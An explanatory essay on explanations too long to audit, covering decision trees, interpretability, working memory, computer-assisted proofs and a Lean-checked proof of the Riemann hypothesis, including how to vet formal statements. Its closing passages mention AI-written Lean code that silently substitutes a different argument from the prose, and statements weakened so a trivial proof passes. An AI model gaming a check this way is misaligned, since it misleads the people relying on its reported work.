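# Explanations that can be read but are too long for any human to audit

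## What separates reading an explanation from checking and understanding it?

An explanation is legible when it consists of symbols and rules that a trained person can read, one piece at a time. Some legible explanations are still too long for anyone to audit, which means checking them well enough to find any important error with the time and people available. Mathematicians have this problem with computer-assisted proofs, and engineers have it with large programs. It also affects people who oversee AI systems, because they need some account of how a system works to judge whether its behaviour is acceptable.

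A hospital might sort incoming patients with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each branch ends in a risk score. One question might be whether the patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Even if the tree has 50,000 nodes, about half of them questions and half scores, any nurse can read any one of them. If the branches are about equally long, a nurse can also work out one patient's score by hand, because it takes only about 15 questions. But finding out whether a patient with chest pain could ever be rated low-risk means searching the tree, and working out one patient's score reveals almost nothing about the other 25,000 or so branches.

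People tend to call systems "readable" or "transparent" without distinguishing four things: reading the symbols, following each step, checking the whole, and understanding why the result holds. A person can do any of the first three without being able to do the next.

A person can read an explanation without following it. In 1959 James McKay published a proof, a few lines long, of a classic theorem about groups. (A group is a collection of elements that can be multiplied together, in which one element acts as 1 and every element has an inverse.) Early in the proof, McKay states that a group of *n* elements has *n*^(*p*−1) lists of *p* elements whose product is 1. A student may know every symbol in that statement and not see why it is true. *Understanding in Mathematics*, by Hamami and Morris, supplies the missing step, which is that the first *p* − 1 entries can be any elements, and the last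 must then be the inverse of their product.

The nurse can follow every step of the tree she looks at without having checked the whole. An older case is *Principia Mathematica*, in which Russell and Whitehead set out their mathematics in fully formal symbols over 2,500 pages. Calude and Müller (2009) recall in *Formal Proof* that Russell believed no human being would ever read it through.

The newest example of checking without understanding concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code. In Lean, a proof assistant, people or programs write proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and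 its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They end the statement by looking forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

### Verifying a proof and understanding it

In 1908, Henri Poincaré distinguished checking a proof from understanding it. He wrote that some readers are satisfied once they have seen that each step obeys the rules, but most want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians writing under a shared pen name, likewise argued in 1950 that someone who has only verified the deductions one by one, without looking for the ideas that led to this particular chain of them, has not really understood the proof.

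Hamami and Morris, who quote both passages, turn the remark into a definition. They say that a person understands a proof when she can reconstruct the plan behind it. The plan is a tree whose root is the intention to prove the theorem, and each intention splits into more specific ones until only single inferences remain. The reader has to recover the tree's structure and reproduce, by her own reasoning, the choices that produced it.

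Their toy example is the claim that *n*² + 3*n* is even for every whole number *n*. The proof first puts *n* = 2*k* and gets 2(2*k*² + 3*k*), then puts *n* = 2*k* + 1 and gets 2(2*k*² + 5*k* + 2). Both results are even, so the claim holds. A reader can check this with a minute of algebra, and if she sees that the plan is to treat even and odd numbers separately, she could have written the proof herself. Yet she may still be unable to say, without redoing the algebra, whether the claim still holds if the 3 becomes a 5 or a 4. Factoring the expression as *n*(*n* + 3) shows that it is even because one of *n* and *n* + 3 is always even. The same is true for any odd number in place of the 3. With a 4 the claim fails, since *n* = 1 gives 5.

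Being able to say what would change if the conditions changed is a good working test of understanding. Calude and Müller list 20 "symptoms" of understanding, including being able to indicate where a proof needs a certain hypothesis and discuss how changing the hypotheses changes the conclusion. They offer this as a loose list, and they think understanding, unlike correctness, probably cannot be formally defined.

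McKay's proof does badly on this test for most first-time readers, which is why Hamami and Morris chose it as an example of a proof that is easy to verify but hard to understand. The theorem is that if a prime number *p* divides *n*, the number of elements in a finite group, then *p* also divides the number of solutions of *x*^*p* = 1. McKay takes all lists of *p* group elements whose product is 1 and puts two lists in the same family if one is a rotation of the other. A list whose entries are all the same is alone in its family, and every other family has exactly *p* members. So the total number of lists, *n*^(*p*−1), equals the number of lists with identical entries plus a multiple of *p*. Since *p* divides the total, it also divides the number of lists with identical entries, which correspond exactly to the solutions. A reader may check every line and still not know why anyone would think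 of rotating lists, or notice that the claim about family size needs *p* to be prime. With 4 in place of *p*, the list *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* has only two distinct rotations, so its family has two members instead of four.

On this account, understanding comes in degrees, because a reader may have rebuilt only some branches of the plan. That describes fairly well where readers of the Riemann proof stood in early December 2026. Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page working guide, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Holtz's (2026) *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* gives a much shorter derivation but does not derive one arithmetic bound. No human planned the whole argument, which may matter, but Hamami and Morris do not think this rules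 out understanding, because a reader can proceed as if there were a plan and build one that works.

### Plain parts and an opaque whole

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The network multiplies the input numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed operation to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process. Training nudges the weights until the outputs are good on a large set of examples.

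Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, disputed the contrast people often draw between such networks as black boxes and decision trees as transparent by asking what "transparent" means. It can mean that a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, carry out every calculation that leads to the output, which Lipton calls simulatability. It can also mean that each part has a plain meaning, which Lipton calls decomposability. The hospital's tree is decomposable throughout. Whether it is simulatable depends on whether one counts the whole tree or only the path to a single prediction, since the tree's size can grow much faster than the path's length.

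"Reasonable time" is a matter of judgement, but Lipton argues that human capacity is so limited that people would disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. So no type of model is interpretable by nature. An unwieldy rule list or deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network, such as one with 20 weights, whose output a person could compute in a few minutes with a pocket calculator.

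This argument rests on definitions, not an experiment, and it proves less than a quick reading might suggest. Someone can confirm the small network's output by calculating it by hand and still not know what any of the 20 weights stands for.

Readers also can't always rely on the plain meaning of a part. In Lipton's example, a model predicts flu risk as a weighted sum of factors, and the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Even a rule that fits the data can mislead a reader who does not know why it fits. Lipton cites a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, those patients would have received less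 aggressive treatment, and the pattern would no longer have held.

### Time and memory

The basic sum for checking is short:

checking time = length ÷ reading rate

Suppose a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour and works 2,000 hours a year. Researchers have measured how fast people review code, but 300 is a round number chosen for illustration. At that rate, one million lines take about 3,333 hours, or 1.7 working years. The table applies the same rate to the hospital's tree, counting each node as one line, and to the Riemann proof. Rubinstein gives the proof's length in its original form and in the two shorter editions that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced with Claude within a week.

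| Explanation | Lines | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 50,000 | 167 | 0.08 |
| Riemann proof, compact edition | 76,000 | 253 | 0.13 |
| Riemann proof, readable edition | 300,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Illustration | 1,000,000 | 3,333 | 1.7 |
| Riemann proof, original | 17,000,000 | 56,667 | 28 |

This calculation is crude because it treats every line as equally hard. The two short editions give reason to doubt this, since the one meant for readers is about four times as long as the other. Twenty-eight people could divide the original between them and finish in a year, but then the proof would not be surveyable, because no single person would have worked through it as a whole.

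Formal proofs are long because they leave nothing out. Calude and Müller illustrate this with a fact so obvious that an expert might not bother to state it: writing a string of symbols *y* after a string *x* produces a string that extends *x*. Their informal proof is a short paragraph, but one of the formal versions takes more than thirty lines.

Long explanations are hard to check because people have limited memory as well as limited time. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) treat shortness as necessary for an interpretable explanation because people can read and remember only so much, though they don't treat it as sufficient. People rely on working memory to keep information available briefly while they reason with it. Psychologists measure its capacity in chunks, which are groups of items that someone holds in mind as one unit. The letters F, B and I are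 three items to a small child and one chunk to most American adults. George Miller famously estimated the capacity at seven chunks, give or take two. Nelson Cowan later revised it to four, give or take one, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*.

*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments by Chen and Cowan that support the lower figure. When the task kept people from silently repeating the words, they recalled about three chunks, and a well-learned pair of words counted as one chunk, just as a single word did. Researchers still dispute whether working memory has a fixed number of slots. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* contrasts the fixed-slot theory with one in which people can hold any number of items, but each less precisely as the number grows.

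These results come from laboratory memory tasks, whereas a person checking a proof has paper and can turn back a page. Working memory therefore limits how many parts of an explanation she can compare at once, but not the length of an explanation she can follow step by step. If rule 212 and rule 31,400 of the hospital's tree give opposite scores to nearly identical patients, she will not find the fault by looking at either rule alone.

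### Why published weights explain nothing to a reader

In October 2026 the French company Mistral put the weights of its model Mistral Large 4 online for anyone to download. The model has one trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them on any one task (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The weights and the layout of the network together describe the model completely, since a computer needs nothing more to produce its outputs. A person can read this description in the limited sense that it is a list of numbers with fixed rules for multiplying and adding them. At one number a second, reading the whole list would take about 139,000 working years, and reading the part used on a single task would take about 7,200. No one could therefore trace even one task through the model by hand, as the nurse could trace one patient through the tree.

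Reading the weights faster would not help, because a single weight has no plain meaning. Knowing that one weight is 0.013 tells a reader about as much about the network as knowing one molecule's position tells them about a gas. *Understanding understanding* (2020) points out that networks end up with different weights if they start training from different initial values or see the same examples in a different order.

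*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) describes the gap between having a network's full description and understanding how it works. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. After training, researchers have all the weights and can compute anything they like about them, but they cannot explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. Lillicrap and Kording draw a comparison with tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe can be played out in 255,168 ways, but three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Nobody knows such a short list for Go, and a player who learns any small set of rules could still improve a great deal by learning others. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks with broad, human-like abilities resemble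 Go, though they allow that someone may yet find a compact description.

One proposal is to study the training recipe, which is short and tells an engineer how to build the next network. But for an overseer, this is a poor substitute for understanding the network itself, because the recipe is the same whether the finished network treats asthma as raising or lowering a patient's risk. That depends on the weights, and nobody can tell which it is by reading them.

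## Is a proof nobody can read through still a reason to believe?

Mathematicians have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with the help of a computer. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours.

Appel and Haken's argument starts by supposing that some maps need five colours, and picks one of these with as few countries as possible. Suppose this map includes a country with only three neighbours. One could shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that its neighbours don't use. Four colours would then be enough, so the smallest five-colour map has no such country. Appel and Haken drew up a long list of other arrangements of countries. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025)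 puts the number at 1,936. They showed that the smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one arrangement on the list but could not contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

Ruling out one of these arrangements is like ruling out the country with three neighbours, but takes far more work. A computer needed more than a thousand hours to rule out the whole list. A mathematician can read any one case, much as a nurse can read any one question in the hospital's decision tree, but nobody could work through all the cases by hand.

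### Tymoczko's objection and the replies

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko wrote that a proof convinces the mathematicians who follow it, is surveyable, and can in principle be rewritten in a formal logic. He thought Appel and Haken's proof was not surveyable. Mathematicians believed the part they could not survey because a computer's output indicated that every case came out as needed. But a computer run is a physical event, and people can know only from experience whether the machine and its program worked. Tymoczko therefore described the proof as a traditional proof with a gap filled by a well-planned experiment. He argued that if mathematicians call the result a theorem, they have changed what they mean by "proof", and mathematics has become partly empirical.

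Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians. One of them, Simon, is a genius who proves many important results in the ordinary way. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check, and the other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form. People have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but those grounds also come from experience.

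One reply is that Appel and Haken only took an old method to an extreme. Mathematicians have always split problems into cases, as in the proof that *n*² + 3*n* is even, and it is hard to see why two cases should be acceptable and 1,936 should not. The philosopher Paul Teller added in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. That answers Tymoczko's claim about the meaning of the word, but it gives no reason to think the computer checked the cases correctly.

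Another reply is that many readers could share the work. If 200 mathematicians each checked about ten arrangements, they could in principle cover the list, though each would have to trust the other 199 for the rest. Mathematicians were already used to this. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, has a printed proof that Yu and Jia estimate at about ten thousand journal pages, and most people who use the theorem rely on specialists who have read parts of the proof.

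People also make more mistakes than computers in long, repetitive checks. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem that was short enough for anyone to survey, but it contained an error that Percy Heawood found only eleven years later. Computers fail too. Yu and Jia give the example of the 1994 Pentium chip, which got some divisions wrong. A faulty program or chip tends to repeat its mistake, so running the same program twice on the same machine adds little assurance compared with running different programs on different machines.

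These replies leave Tymoczko with a weaker conclusion than he wanted. Belief in the four colour theorem does depend on evidence about a machine, but belief in a 300-page proof also depends on evidence, in this case about people, for instance that the referee paid attention and still remembered page 40 correctly at page 290. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in 1980 that ordinary proofs had relied on empirical assumptions all along. Computers made those assumptions easier to notice and, in some cases, to test.

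### Proofs that nobody wants to read

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about interpretability) and Alan Perlis made a different objection. They were criticizing program verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* argued that a written proof does not by itself make mathematicians believe a theorem. Their belief grows as colleagues read the proof, explain it at a blackboard, simplify it and use it in their own work, because a serious mistake would probably turn up along the way. The paper cited Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and added that most of these are ignored.

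In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs would not earn the trust that a well-known theorem earns, because such proofs would get no attention. They imagined a programmer who puts a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Few people would read that proof, and no one would lecture on it or borrow an idea from it.

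The main answer is that people can read the checker instead of the proof. A small program can check every step of a long proof, and a community can study that program as closely as mathematicians study a famous theorem, then use it for thousands of proofs. Engineers have since verified substantial software this way. Yu and Jia mention CompCert, a verified compiler, and seL4, the verified core of an operating system. The original seL4 proof was about 200,000 lines long, for a program of about 8,700 lines. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said nobody would read roughly this sort of proof, but its dullness turned out not to matter much for trust.

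Their argument about specifications was stronger. A proof that a program meets its specification is worth little if the specification is wrong, and for many programs nobody knows how to write a good one. They were also right that a proof written only for a checker gives people few ideas to reuse.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is an extreme case of this. Three positive whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple has a single colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The colouring for 7,824 is easy to check, since it fits on a few pages and a short program can test every triple. To prove that no colouring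 works for 7,825, they turned each triple into two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and at least one is blue, and had a program show that no colouring meets all the conditions.

The resulting certificate takes up about 200 terabytes. According to Yu and Jia, a computing cluster needs about two days to recheck it. A person reading a megabyte of text a day, or about two novels, would need more than 500,000 years to read it all.

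The result is more secure than that comparison suggests, because nobody has to read the certificate to be convinced. A mathematician can read the short argument that turns the colouring problem into a list of conditions, and can study a proof that the checking program never accepts a bad certificate. But someone who reads both still won't know what is special about 7,825. The certificate contains a refutation of every possible colouring, but nobody has found a more general reason in it, if one exists.

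### The release of the Riemann proof

Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859 (TechSpot, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, 2026). It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how far the primes stray from their average pattern. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros lie on a single line.

When Levent Alpöge announced the proof he had found with Claude, he released four pages of remarks and 175,187 files of Lean code, but no paper explaining the argument. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of those files had comments, the notes programmers leave for human readers. The code was about seven times as long as Lean's whole mathematical library. Much of it built tools that the library lacked, and the final argument used only 6.6% of the code.

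Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He had produced a prose version, which he said was over 250,000 pages long, but thought it too unreadable to post. Three days later he said that the number was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true length as 60,000 pages. The correction makes little difference to an audit, because a mathematician who read ten pages every working day would still need about 24 years to read 60,000 pages, compared with 100 years for 250,000.

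Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a more readable attempt on the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written for human readers. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. So there was better reason to believe the 17 million lines, which nobody could read through, than the draft, which a specialist could.

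### Is the theorem true?

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof because several independently written programs had checked it and dozens of people had compiled the code themselves. The best thing about this evidence is that it does not depend on whether Claude is honest or Alpöge is careful. The Martians had to trust Simon, but anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the checks on Alpöge's files.

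The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes mathematicians' dependence on AI companies, responded on the day of the release. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) claims that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. This is still true in the sense that no one has followed the whole argument in their own head. But few people could say they had done that for the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians have used for decades. If "full certainty" means the highest standard of checking that mathematicians apply to anything, the Riemann proof met it within a day.

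Knowing that the hypothesis is true is useful even to people who don't know why it is. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". These results no longer need the "if". In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he had to assume a generalised form of the hypothesis to guarantee that the test always gives the right answer. Alpöge and Claude proved the form that the test needs, so the test is now known to always be right, and programmers can rely on it without reading the proof.

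Tymoczko's 1979 doubts therefore give little reason here to question whether the result is true. He would still be right that the evidence is partly empirical, but it is better evidence than mathematicians have for most of the theorems they use.

### Does anyone know why it is true?

McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

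The Association for Human Mathematics is more persuasive on this point. It argues that the hypothesis was valuable mainly because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that the new proof does not advance understanding in the same way. It also complains that no human can reasonably claim responsibility for the document. A reader puzzled by a step in an ordinary proof can ask the author why it is there and expect an answer. Alpöge could explain the ideas he began with, but he wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end and that he lacked expertise in some of the mathematics it used. Running the code through another checker would not address either complaint.

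In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof gives a mathematician a reason to believe a theorem without relying on someone else's word, because she can in principle check all of it herself. They say a proof can do this only if people can understand and share it. For most of history, finding a proof also meant grasping the ideas that make the theorem true, but mathematicians still came to treat fully formal proofs as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

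Part of the dispute is about the word "proof". If a proof has to give people insight, then mathematicians could know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without having a proof of it, which sounds odd but isn't a contradiction. The point about relying on other people's word is a matter of degree, since De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians use tools from fields they don't know and have to trust the specialists. They also accept that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Their case is strongest on insight. A correct argument that nobody understands still gives mathematicians one theorem, but understanding it may help them prove others.

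Alpöge expects that, with more time, the method will also prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. Someone who understood the argument could identify the steps that would have to change and say whether they can be changed. The Lean code is a complete proof of the narrower result, but running it again will not show whether the method extends to the wider one.

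The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute holds that formal verification alone does not meet its rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and it must gain broad acceptance.

### Will the explanation come later?

Many people expect the gap to close. Alpöge predicted that others would greatly simplify the argument, probably very soon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought distilling the ideas would take years, according to Torres's summary of his reaction. The mathematician Terence Tao had argued in the summer that his field should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs. In a passage McBurnett quotes, Tao says the most valuable stage is when a result gets "its right proof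 rather than its first proof".

Yu and Jia had warned in 2025 that this might fail. Logicians have shown that some true statements have no substantially shorter proof within a given formal system, and Yu and Jia thought it plausible that AI systems were already producing proofs that could hardly be shortened. The Riemann proof could be shortened, and its compact edition is less than 0.5% as long as the original.

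Nobody knows how long a prose version of the shorter proof would be. Jay estimates just under 1,300 pages by assuming the same number of pages per line as in the original, but that estimate uses the figure of 250,000 pages. With 60,000 pages, the same method gives about 310. Both estimates could be too low, because a line of compressed code probably takes more words to explain.

Shortening a proof does not guarantee that people will understand it. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a new proof of the four colour theorem with 633 arrangements instead of 1,936. It was easier to check but still needed a computer, and fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof, nobody has found one that a person could work through unaided.

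The Riemann proof already looks more promising, because its overall plan is fairly simple. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, contains a map of 14 components and a summary in three stages:

1. Certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a ceiling. In stretches of numbers that can start as far out as one likes, each running from some *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), the sum up to *x* is never much more than the square root of *x*.
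2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, the sums would break through that ceiling somewhere in those stretches. So there is no such zero.
3. The important zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line. With none on the right, there can be none on the left, so they are all on the line.

The last two stages use methods that specialists already understand. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory. A specialist can now explain why the ceiling implies the hypothesis, but explaining why there is a ceiling is much harder. The gaps in the human accounts written so far also concern the ceiling, where Rubinstein leaves assumptions unproved and Holtz's derivation is missing a bound.

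These first attempts also partly support what the Association for Human Mathematics said about dependence on AI companies. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Claude helped to write the shortened code. For now, mathematicians are using commercial models to understand what a commercial model found. The explanations may still be correct, but Lean's kernel can check only the code, so someone has to read the prose carefully.

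Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought mathematicians come to believe a theorem through gatherings like this. Here, mathematicians already believed the result, and the talks are meant to help them understand it. But the crowd came because the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics. A machine-checked proof about a hospital's patient-sorting software would attract very few readers, if any, and they would probably have to be paid.

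## When a machine checks the proof, what must a person still read?

Someone checking a proof about hospital software can skip most of the proof if it is written in Lean. They have to read the formal statement (the code that states the theorem), the definitions it uses and a short list of axioms. They also need a reason to trust the kernel, the part of Lean that checks the proof. Lean can check the rest, whether it is ten lines or 17 million.

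This works because it doesn't matter how the proof was found. People who write proofs in Lean usually rely on tactics, which are programs that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. A tactic can guess, call an AI model or contain mistakes, but it has to produce a proof term, which is a complete derivation in Lean's core language, and the kernel checks that term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* concludes that nobody needs to trust tactics. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid one.

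One very simple theorem is that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair, with a proof of P first and a proof of Q second. The proof term for the theorem is a function that takes such a pair and swaps its entries. The kernel works out that the function returns a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, compares this with the statement, and accepts the term because they match. If the function returned the pair unswapped, the kernel would reject it. The Riemann proof needs vastly more of these comparisons, but they are just as mechanical.

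Every proof also starts from axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, two statements are equal if each implies the other, one can pick an element from any nonempty collection, and related objects become equal when one sorts objects into classes. One command lists the axioms behind any theorem. The list also shows whether part of the proof is missing, because Lean treats a missing proof as an extra axiom.

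### Buzzard's four questions

In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard explained what to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a theorem, particularly if AI wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the four questions together. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
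2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can fail to match the intended one. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. His two lines of Lean say that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*. The code compiles and looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Excluding the case where all three numbers are zero would not fix it, because 0³ + 5³ = 5³. The statement must require *a* and *b* to be positive.

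Nobody could prove Buzzard's version without exploiting a bug, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author adds the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*. Then *c*^*n* is smaller than *a*^*n*, the equation can't hold, and Lean will accept a proof of a few lines under the name "Fermat's Last Theorem". A competent reader would spot that condition in two lines of code, but might miss a similar one in thousands of lines of definitions.

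Sometimes the code doesn't cover the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who heard only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

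Compiling the code needs less judgement but can need a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean code can compile without proving the statement on the screen. The author may have left a gap, added an axiom or changed the notation so that familiar symbols mean something else. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends ruling this out with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement but no proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, including every definition it depends on, and that the proof uses only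 permitted axioms. The manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and advises checking them this way.

### How the Riemann proof passed

Alpöge and Claude proved a formal statement that others had already written in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is two lines long: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Mathematicians have always set aside the zeros at the negative even numbers. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

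The number theorist Andrew Sutherland ran most of the other checks on the day of the release, with help from Claude Code. He recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) that all the proof's modules (files of code) compiled without errors, and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered Mathlib's definitions. Lean's kernel then rechecked every module and rejected none.

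Sutherland also exported the proof as a list of definitions and proof terms, which can't run anything. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious program could tamper with the check. The export is about 62 gigabytes, and two independently written checkers accepted all of it, nanoda in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Another checker, lean4lean, checked the compiled modules. It accepted all but five on its default settings, and accepted those five once Sutherland allowed it more steps.

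When Sutherland last updated the page that evening, comparator and the official kernel were still running on the export. The communities reported the next day that both had finished successfully. By then, they had also used two independent tools to compare the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement.

So a person who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can read two lines of code and a page of test results. That is possible only because other people had already defined complex numbers, the zeta function and everything else the statement needs. Con-leche's comparison covered the challenge file's five theorems, including Riemann's, and had to process 51,692 definitions and other declarations. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the library behind those declarations over years, for many purposes, and would probably have noticed if its zeta function were wrong.

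### When the statement itself is long

Other theorems need definitions that Mathlib lacks. The classification of finite simple groups includes 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family, and Mathlib does not yet define most of them. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company Axiom Math directed AI agents that wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean to prove the theorem. Buzzard found that the file containing the final statement imports over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 hold the definitions that determine what the statement means. For the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, a person has to read over 10,000 lines to learn what the formal statement means.

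The table compares these figures with those for seL4, the verified operating-system core. It uses the earlier illustrative rate of 300 lines an hour.

| Theorem or system | A person reads | Hours | A machine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 2 lines, if they trust Mathlib | under 0.01 | 17 million lines |
| Finite simple groups | 5,600 lines | 19 | 43.1 million lines |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | over 10,000 lines | over 33 | no proof |
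| seL4 | 4,900 lines | 16 | 200,000 lines |

A person can manage nineteen hours of reading, whereas the whole proof of the classification would take about 72 working years. Yet in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable, because a classification claims that a list is complete. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

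The figures for seL4 come from Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified it and reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years, including the tools they built. Their specification, written for the proof assistant Isabelle, was about 4,900 lines, more than half as long as the program. The specification is still easier to reason about than the program because it leaves out most details of how the program manages memory. The team later used it to prove properties that take only a sentence to describe, such as that one application cannot change another's data without permission. The original proof assumed, among other things, that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct.

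People may also want to read a prose proof, and checking the code does not check the prose. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system told to produce code that compiles can replace a faulty argument with a different one that works, and the kernel's check will not reveal that the original was faulty.

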